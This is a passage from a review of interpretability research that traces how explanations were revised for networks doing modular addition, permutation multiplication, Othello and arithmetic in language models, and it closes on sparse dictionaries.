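McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, started instead from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Because 91 = 7 × 13, the theorem guarantees that each pair of remainders matches exactly one number below 91. A network could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results. Each of the two lists is a coset, which here means a set of numbers that differ by multiples of 7 or of 13.

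At first the evidence supported this idea, because networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide it, and the team found no meaningful difference between neurons for the two kinds of frequency. The theorem is also no use for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors.

The researchers therefore loosened the idea of a coset. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, the same wave is highest at 0 and almost as high at 6 and 61, then a little lower at 12 and 55. These numbers form an approximate coset. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is

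cos(2π*f*(*a*−*s*)/*n*) + cos(2π*f*(*b*−*t*)/*n*),

where *n* is the modulus, *f* is the frequency, and *s* and *t* are shifts that differ between neurons. Such a neuron responds when the answer is in a particular approximate coset. The network combines many of these responses to find the one number that fits them all, in what the team calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction *δ* of the maximum score, provided that

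*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For a 50% chance of a margin of one tenth, this gives 4 frequencies for a modulus of 113 and only 12 for a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out the same general algorithm. This simplifies the account, but partly by leaving out how a particular network combines *a* and *b*, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. They also found that some one-layer networks learn about *n*/2 frequencies, and that adding another layer or a learned representation of the inputs reduces this to a few. They don't know why, and wonder whether the network learns "something significantly different that both we, and prior work, fail to see".

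An overlapping team then asked whether the clock and the pizza differ at all. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, took all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and studied the shape that their joint inputs trace out over every pair of numbers. If θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, the candidates are:

| Shape | Coordinates | Algorithm |
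|---|---|---|
| Circle | cos(θₐ+θ_b), sin(θₐ+θ_b) | Clock |
| Disc | cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b | Pizza |
| Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b | Not previously described |

They proved that if the shifts for the two inputs follow the same distribution, neurons of the form above give a disc or a torus, never the clock's circle. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The networks with ordinary attention and fixed attention both produced discs in the first layer, as did a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock. A design that kept the two numbers side by side instead of adding them produced the torus. In deeper networks, later layers could turn the disc into a circle.

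The paper concludes that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The evidence for the disc is strong, but some of the paper's own measurements don't fully support this conclusion. When the researchers repeated the earlier test of how the scores respond to small changes in *a* and *b*, they still found what they call a very strong difference between the two designs. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to *a* + *b*, because attention does a little of the multiplication. These networks may mostly use the pizza algorithm, with a small contribution from the clock. The paper also aims to defend the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks learn similar mechanisms, against an apparent counterexample. Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description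 is.

### Shuffles as matrices

The 120 ways to rearrange five things are called permutations, and together they form the group S5. Doing one permutation and then another gives a result that is also one of the 120. This result is called their product and, unlike a sum, it can depend on the order. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks with one hidden layer to compute the product of any two permutations.

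They proposed that the network uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each permutation *a* so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. The network would look up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiply them to get ρ(*ab*), and score each possible answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. If *c* is correct, *abc*⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so its matrix is the identity and the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the clock is a special case.

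The idea came from mathematics the team already knew. According to their acknowledgements, the project began with a conversation at a party, and Sam Marks came up with the core of the algorithm, which Nanda then completed.

The evidence looked good. The traces of just two representations explained 85% of the variance in the network's 120 scores. The sign representation records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to ρ(*ab*) in the standard representation, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that corresponded to ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) made no difference.

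Two results fit the team's explanation less well. In the neurons for the standard representation, the product ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11% of the variance, while ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) together accounted for 77%. The team showed that the 11% was the part that mattered, but not exactly how the neurons produced it. The team had also expected networks to favour simpler representations, but networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size.

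### Shuffles as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network design but argued instead that the networks sort permutations into sets, without multiplying any matrices.

Five cards in a row can be permuted in 120 ways, and 24 of these permutations leave the first card where it is. These 24 form a subgroup, because doing one after another still leaves the first card in place. Another 24 move the first card to the second position, another 24 move it to the third, and so on. These five sets are cosets of the subgroup. The 60 even permutations also form a subgroup, and its two cosets are the even permutations and the 60 odd ones.

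The simplest neuron that the team found uses this second division. It receives +1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd. For the right permutation the signs are reversed. The neuron adds the two numbers and applies ReLU:

| Left | Right | Sum | Output | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
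| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The neuron is active only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd. A second neuron, with all the signs reversed, is active only when the left is odd and the right is even. The product is odd exactly when one of these two neurons is active.

Other neurons work similarly with the positions of cards. Suppose a neuron checks whether two shuffles together move card 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. If those positions are the same, card 1 ends up in position 5. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the first of these positions, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the second. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the positions match, so if the neuron is active, card 1 has not ended up in position 5. Twenty-five such checks, one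 for each combination of card and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

The team came across this pattern in a histogram of one neuron's inputs, which took only a few distinct values. They then tested every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S5 and measured how much its input varied within each coset. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six things, more than 99% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them the variation within cosets was close to zero. In 126 of the S5 networks, removing every neuron that did not fit any subgroup left the accuracy unchanged. In the other two, accuracy fell to 99% and 98%.

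Stander and colleagues then went back over the evidence for matrix multiplication. Most of it fitted cosets as well:

| Evidence for matrix multiplication | How it fits the coset account |
|---|---|
| The scores follow the traces of a few representations | Counting the cosets that a candidate answer shares with the true product gives scores with a similar pattern |
| The weights are concentrated on a few representations | Functions that are constant on the right cosets are concentrated in the same way |
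| Removing the key components ruins the network | The coset neurons make up those components |
| The hidden layer contains the product of the matrices | It does not fit: the team found no such product, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers |

The matrix multiplication account also failed to explain some of their evidence. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven basic representations, so the two accounts divide the neurons differently. The average correlation between output weights was 81% for neurons that followed the same coset, but about zero for neurons that followed different but closely related subgroups.

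One experiment replaced ReLU with the absolute value. In the table for the sign neuron, this changes the output in the last row from 0 to 2, so a single neuron can separate even products from odd ones. The coset account therefore predicts that the network should improve, which the matrix multiplication account gives no reason to expect. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

But the experiment is not specific evidence for cosets either. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) also replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 networks that added modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has no useful subgroups, so these networks cannot be using exact cosets. Their loss still fell, from 0.071 to 0.0045. This happens because ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the halves of *x* cancel out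 when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right. Stander and colleagues' other interventions also gave similar results on these networks.

### A stricter test

Wu and colleagues thought both accounts were right about individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain the ReLU step. The coset account requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the product is in a certain coset. Many choices of inputs meet this requirement, but the network will fail if they also nearly cancel in too many other cases.

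What both teams had missed was a finite set of vectors. For permutations of four things, the standard matrices are the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, and each of them shuffles its four corners. For five things, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices shuffle in this way a ρ-set. If the inputs are *x* and *y*, the score for a possible answer *z* is

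−Σ **b**ᵀρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)**b′** × ReLU[**a**ᵀ(**b** − **b′**)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors **b** and **b′** in the ρ-set, and **a** is a fixed vector. If *z* is correct, the matrix in the middle is the identity, so the first factor is the overlap between **b** and **b′**. The overlap is largest when the two vectors are the same, but then the ReLU factor is zero. Because of the minus sign, a large overlap would lower the score, and the correct answer puts the largest overlaps where they do not count.

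Both earlier accounts follow from this one. The neurons use the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified. The permutations that leave a particular vector in place form a subgroup, so the neurons' inputs are constant on its cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has the new form exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams observed. They added that there is at least one neuron for each pair of vectors and that all these neurons share the same **a**. This also explains why networks favour the standard representation. Its smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other representation has 10 vectors and needs 100.

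To test the explanation, they used it to prove how accurate a network is. A program receives the network's weights and the explanation, and takes four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out how far the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the ideal network.
3. It works out the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
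4. It counts the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of them right.

The guarantee is true even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then be close to 0%, because the ideal network will be far from the real one. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs also gives its accuracy, without any explanation. The team therefore required the proof to be compact, meaning that it takes less work than trying every pair. With ρ-sets, the ideal network has the same lead for every pair, so one run is enough for the second step. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

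The team trained 100 networks on S5. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and in many of those the researchers could see where the network departed from the explanation. For example, some lacked pairs of vectors, and others used more than one **a**. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

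A poor result in this test is weaker evidence than a good one, because it may come from the way someone turned an informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues say they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they did this for cosets. All the networks they examined showed the coset pattern, including those that the ρ-set explanation did not cover. Still, the test showed how much of the network's accuracy each explanation could account for, which the earlier experiments had not shown.

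### What led to each revision

Most of the hypotheses came from known mathematics. Matrix multiplication came from representation theory, and exact cosets for addition came from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Both hypotheses turned out to be partly wrong. McCracken and colleagues noticed the problem with exact cosets before publishing because they tried many moduli and found frequencies that an algorithm based on the theorem would not need. Chughtai and colleagues tried seven groups, and their measurements seemed to fit the matrix multiplication hypothesis every time.

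Changing the network also helped Zhong and colleagues find the pizza algorithm. They held the attention constant, which removed the easiest way to multiply. Until then, nobody had much reason to look for an algorithm that didn't use multiplication.

The search through all 156 subgroups could show which subgroup a neuron followed, but it could not have found the ρ-sets, because they concern how the neurons fit together. The idea of looking at subgroups came before the search. Stander and colleagues first noticed the same concentration on a few representations that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and thought of cosets only after looking closely at the raw inputs to the neurons.

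The compact proofs were more useful for revealing gaps in the researchers' understanding than for filling them. Wu and colleagues write that they realized they did not yet understand some networks when they failed to get good guarantees. But they guessed one of the key relations by analogy with modular addition, and a team member predicted that the vectors would form a ρ-set.

### Errors or partial truths

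One could read this history as a series of mistakes by people who started with too few ideas. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered their networks, Stander and colleagues that they had done so completely, and Chughtai and colleagues that they could completely characterise what networks learn on their task. Later researchers found important structure missing from each account. The missing structure was usually in the nonlinear step where the network combines its two inputs. Multiplication was the obvious candidate for that step because the trigonometric identities and the matrices both require it.

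But much of each explanation survived. The circles appear in both the clock and the pizza, and the two formulas for the scores differ by a single factor. Wu and colleagues also describe an account by Yip and colleagues in which a layer of ReLU neurons adds in a cycle by approximating an integral, and the result is proportional to the pizza formula. The agreement is more exact for permutations, because a neuron has the ρ-set property exactly when it has both earlier properties. The matrix multiplication explanation may even be right for slightly different networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues proved that when neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU, the solution with the largest margin between right and wrong answers matches what Chughtai and colleagues observed.

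The second reading fits the permutation networks better. Modular addition is less settled, since researchers still disagree about whether the clock exists in the networks that inspired it. Even where the explanations agree, their agreement is limited evidence that the networks do nothing else. All of the explanations come from Fourier analysis and group theory, and some people worked on more than one, including Nanda and Chan, who helped write both the clock paper and the matrix paper. People with similar training may agree because they miss the same things. About half of the S5 networks still lack an explanation that passes the strictest test.

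These networks are also unusually convenient to study. Stander and colleagues list advantages such as access to every possible input, a small network, and a task mathematicians understand thoroughly. Group theory gave them a complete list of subgroups to search, and there is no such list for what a language model might do with a paragraph of text. Larger networks will therefore probably be harder to explain. But a network that performs only one task may leave room for more rival explanations than one that performs many, as Méloux and colleagues found with logic gates. Compact proofs would also be harder to use on larger networks. Wu and colleagues could compare their guarantees with the exact accuracy because trying every input took about two seconds, and nobody can try every input to a language model.

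## Game-playing and language models: where human concepts fitted and where they did not

Researchers who studied modular addition could take hypotheses from mathematics that describes the task exactly. Less mathematics of this kind is available for board games or ordinary text, so researchers studying networks trained on them usually begin with the concepts people use for the same activity. In the best-studied examples, a network trained on Othello and language models that add numbers, some of these concepts were close to what the networks use and others were misleading.

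### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games with legal moves. It received 20 million games, each written only as a list of squares such as D3, with no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The team then chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so the network had not simply memorised games.

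The team suspected that the network tracked the board, so they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one extra nonlinear step were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The team then edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

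Neel Nanda, who had described the clock algorithm, suspected that the nonlinear probes were too powerful and obscured something simpler. In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing that some individual neurons were active on every other move. One neuron responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held the current player's.

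This suggested new labels for the probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding one of the probes' directions to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board. The network's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors for the new board, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated editing method and 2.72 with no edit.

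A little arithmetic shows why the first labels failed. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let *m* be +1 when a square holds the mover's own disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then *t* × *m*:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | *t* × *m* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 × 1 = 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | 1 × −1 = −1 | White |
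| White | Mine | −1 × 1 = −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 × −1 = 1 | Black |

The network stores *m* (whether a piece is "mine" or "yours") along a direction, but a linear probe cannot multiply it by *t* (whose turn it is). Over a whole game, "mine" means black half the time and white the other half, so *m* alone does not indicate colour. Such a probe can at best recognise the empty squares and guess the colour of the rest. About half the squares are empty on average, so it would be right about 75% of the time, almost exactly what Nanda and colleagues measured for black-and-white probes. Nanda also trained a linear probe on odd moves only. It was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on even moves once its output was reversed. The nonlinear probes had probably been multiplying *m* by *t* themselves.

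Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that the rules for a legal move in Othello depend only on which discs are the player's own, and that the network plays both sides. People tend to picture the board in black and white because they look at it from outside. Anyone could have proposed the right hypothesis, that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", because these are familiar concepts, but the first team hadn't tried it.

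Experts also disagreed about the outcome beforehand. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the representation would turn out to be linear, even though the original probes were nonlinear, while Martin Wattenberg, who helped write the original paper, expected it to be nonlinear. Olah's prediction came from a general belief about how networks store features. That belief was a good reason to keep looking, but it did not specify the new labels, which Nanda found only by examining neurons.

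### What the board leaves out

If the network worked out the board and then chose its moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this was usually true early in a game. But from about the 30th move, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and more often as the board filled up. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't need the full board may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut.

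A probe may be able to read the board from a network even if that representation has no effect on the network's moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks of several sizes. A network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes could read about nine in ten squares from one-layer networks. But editing the board representation in those networks did not change their predictions in the expected way. Edits to the last two layers of an eight-layer network had no effect, although probes were almost perfect there.

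Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain individual neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They described each position by 320 yes-or-no facts, covering who held each square, which square had just been played and which discs had just flipped. For every neuron, a program then built a decision tree that predicted the neuron's activation by checking at most four of these facts in turn. A typical rule is "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

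To test the rules, the team switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when the move was legal because of a different pattern. The rules therefore identify neurons that matter, but switching them off usually didn't have this effect, so other parts of the network must also contribute. The remaining 1,135 neurons may follow longer rules, or rules about facts that were not among the 320. Those 320 included flipped discs because Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network represents them, so the rules the program could find depended on what people had discovered by then.

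Even the successful linear probes missed some structure. They consist of 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a state, and nothing in them connects "D3 is mine" with "D4 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each state. A linear map turns the activation into a matrix **B**, and the score for a square *s* being in state *c* is

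**r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀.

For a fixed square and state, the new probe's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so the probe contains a linear probe for every combination of square and state. In the full-sized version, these matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. A smaller version reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. The vectors for the squares also formed an arrangement that reflects the board's rows and columns, though the training never specified which squares were neighbours.

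Lee and colleagues chose this form because people naturally separate squares from the pieces on them. A version that split each square further into a row and a column was about equally accurate, so high accuracy does not show which division the network uses, if it uses either. Over four years, the accepted description of how the network represents the board changed from a nonlinear encoding to a list of directions, then to a combination of parts. Each description passed intervention tests when researchers proposed it.

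### Three accounts of addition

Language models have no board for researchers to recover, but people know several ways to add, and researchers can look for these in a model. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain addition with a helix, and Lindsey and colleagues explain it with parallel paths. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models use no algorithm for arithmetic and rely instead on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers.

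The team studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers for a given operation. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for many pairs of numbers and saw recognisable patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. On 226 − 68, it would raise the scores of 158 and nearby numbers, and other neurons would narrow the choice. The researchers listed the types of pattern they had seen, and a program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type.

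Removing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. This is good evidence that the rules describe what the neurons contribute. However, the list of types came from patterns that people could recognise, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The neurons that matched no type had activation patterns that nobody could clearly identify.

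"Heuristics" and "the clock algorithm" sound like opposites, but the two teams studied some of the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at neurons, and found that the inputs to the important ones in GPT-J rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, which is one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. A neuron with a long period is active for a broad range of numbers. The tracing method that Lindsey and colleagues describe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread finds similar divisions in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

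| What the network needs | Helix | Heuristics | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | The linear term and the circle of period 100 | Neurons for ranges such as 150 to 180 | "The sum is near 92" |
| Exact remainder | Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 | Neurons for patterns such as even numbers | "The sum ends in 5" |

The accounts are therefore mostly compatible, since they describe the network at different levels. The helix describes how the network arranges numbers, the heuristics describe single neurons, and the paths describe the order in which groups of features act. The accounts differ on whether components coordinate. In the clock account, components work together to turn the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules whose small contributions add up.

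In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position in the text, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the middle layers use the trigonometric identities from the clock algorithm, but could not isolate that step. They also allowed that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

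### Adding months without a calendar

A later study of that Llama model (Llama-3.1-8B), *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that the model works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It had seemed natural to expect the model to turn halfway round the year, because earlier researchers had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, and small networks use circles to add around a cycle. The study then found a link between the circles and the neurons.

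In the crucial test, the researchers took the part of the activation that held the result for "six months after August" and pasted it into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had rotated around a circle of 12 months, the pasted result could hold only "February". Instead, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the pasted result often gave the correct sum, such as 30 for "20 months after October". In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

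The team found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that the model uses for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a circle of one period. A single neuron appears to follow a simple rule, as Nikankin and colleagues found, but its group computes part of the sum. This fits coordinated circles better than a collection of unrelated rules, at least in this layer of this model. However, to change the answer by moving the model's position on the circles, the team had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They take this as a sign that other parts of the model also influence the result.

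More training did not push the model towards a 12-month circle either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions overall when sums went up to 96. Fine-tuning on the task sharpened the existing circles of period 2, 5 and 10. This happened, as expected, when the training explicitly rewarded such circles, but also when it rewarded only correct answers.

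The obvious guess was wrong because it assumed that a model computes with the same shape it uses to store a concept. Earlier human hypotheses led researchers to that wrong circle, but they also led them to the right ones. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that the team would not have found the mechanism without already knowing that models represent numbers with Fourier features.

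### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Most of these explanations first locate the parts of a model that matter for a task and then interpret them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether parts found this way are the same across examples and whether they are specific to the task. They tested five language models with two to four billion weights on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. They extracted new circuits, rather than re-examining published ones, using two automatic methods that estimate how much each part affects the answer.

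For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The circuit for a task consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples. They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and once with single neurons. These are the results for the two methods:

| Measure | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
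| Median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | 89% and 78% | 4% and 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The large components recur reliably, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The neurons are specific to the task, but few of them recur. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons, so switching to features did not yield units that were both task-specific and recurrent.

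A researcher who finds the same large components on every addition problem might therefore mistake general machinery for an addition mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. The shared components could also be a real part of how the model adds, since a model may use the same operations for many purposes, as Llama does for months and numbers.

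A team's choice of extraction method can also affect which parts it tries to explain more than its choice of task does. With large components, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined parts, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. These automatic circuits are cruder than hand-refined ones, so the figures do not show that any particular published circuit is wrong.

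### Concepts without words

In all of these examples, researchers could eventually state the better explanation in ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this will not always be possible. They cite the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. People still have no name for the general pattern behind the move, if there was one.

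In 2023, Schut and colleagues developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and looked for ones that were new to people but teachable. They successfully taught these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. This shows that a network can hold useful concepts that the strongest human players lack, and that people can learn some of them. But the researchers selected concepts that could be taught and students who were unusually likely to understand them, so we can't tell from the experiment how many concepts no person could learn.

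Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words would reduce confirmation bias. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the unit measures what people mean by sentiment. With a made-up name, people would be more likely to look for differences between the two. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Its demonstrations are mostly about controlling models, such as teaching a model a new word that makes its answers the right length.

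Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description may be able to replace a missing word for any concept, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. The extra length matters less to researchers who need hypotheses than it does in conversation. "The discs of whoever moves next" is longer than "black", but researchers could test it with a probe as soon as somebody had thought of it. AlphaGo's move is a harder case because nobody has a description of any length to test.

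### Do networks arrive at the same features?

If different networks learn the same features, a hypothesis that works for one is a good candidate for the next. The universality hypothesis predicts that networks trained on similar tasks will learn the same features. The Platonic representation hypothesis extends this to networks with different designs and different kinds of data, such as images and text, and holds that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Optimists add that this representation will be close to the human one, so the gap between human concepts and those of the models will shrink as models grow.

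These studies give some evidence of convergence. The Othello networks that Hazineh and colleagues trained from scratch, with one to eight layers, all encoded "mine" and "yours" linearly. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had found the same in networks that play Go. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in all three language models they studied. Lindsey and colleagues compared translations of the same paragraphs and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used more of the same features across languages than a smaller model did. The increase was especially clear between English and Chinese, which do not share a script. Translations have little in common except their meaning, so this suggests that larger models organise text more by meaning, as people do.

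The same studies also limit the claim. The one-layer Othello networks encoded the board but did not use it the way the deeper networks did. A model's design can also rule out an exact match. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B receives each digit of a number separately, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits before it can use anything like their helix.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the optimistic view. They expect networks to keep being fooled by meaningless changes to their inputs that no person would notice or could reason about. The gap between human and model concepts may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen once models can do things that people can't. Evidence from AlphaZero supports this prediction for one game.

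Networks can also converge on a feature that few people would have proposed. Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 recur across models, and although the base of 10 surely comes from human text, nobody learns at school to add by turning several circles at once. Repeated discoveries are also difficult to use as evidence, because researchers who have found circles in one model look for circles in the next. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition for every period from 1 to 150, and could reliably recover only periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Their search was fairly wide and could have found a period that does not suit base 10, but it tested only periodic features.

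## Experiments on what sparse dictionaries can find

Unlike probes, sparse dictionaries do not require anyone to choose the concepts in advance, which seems to help avoid human preconceptions. But the mathematics of training limits which concepts a dictionary can separate, and a person or a language model still has to name the results.

### The case for dictionaries

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for dictionaries, and it begins with their failures. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a dictionary did no better than those that used the original activations. In a separate evaluation, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching part of a dictionary.

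All of these tasks start with a concept someone already has. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. For example, a researcher can check which parts of a dictionary are active while a model writes a poem, without first guessing what the model is representing. Lindsey and colleagues found the planned rhymes and the two addition paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way.

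The same approach works outside interpretability. Movva and colleagues trained a dictionary on numerical representations of news headlines, kept the parts that predicted reader engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternative methods. A dictionary applied to people's ratings of AI answers showed that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

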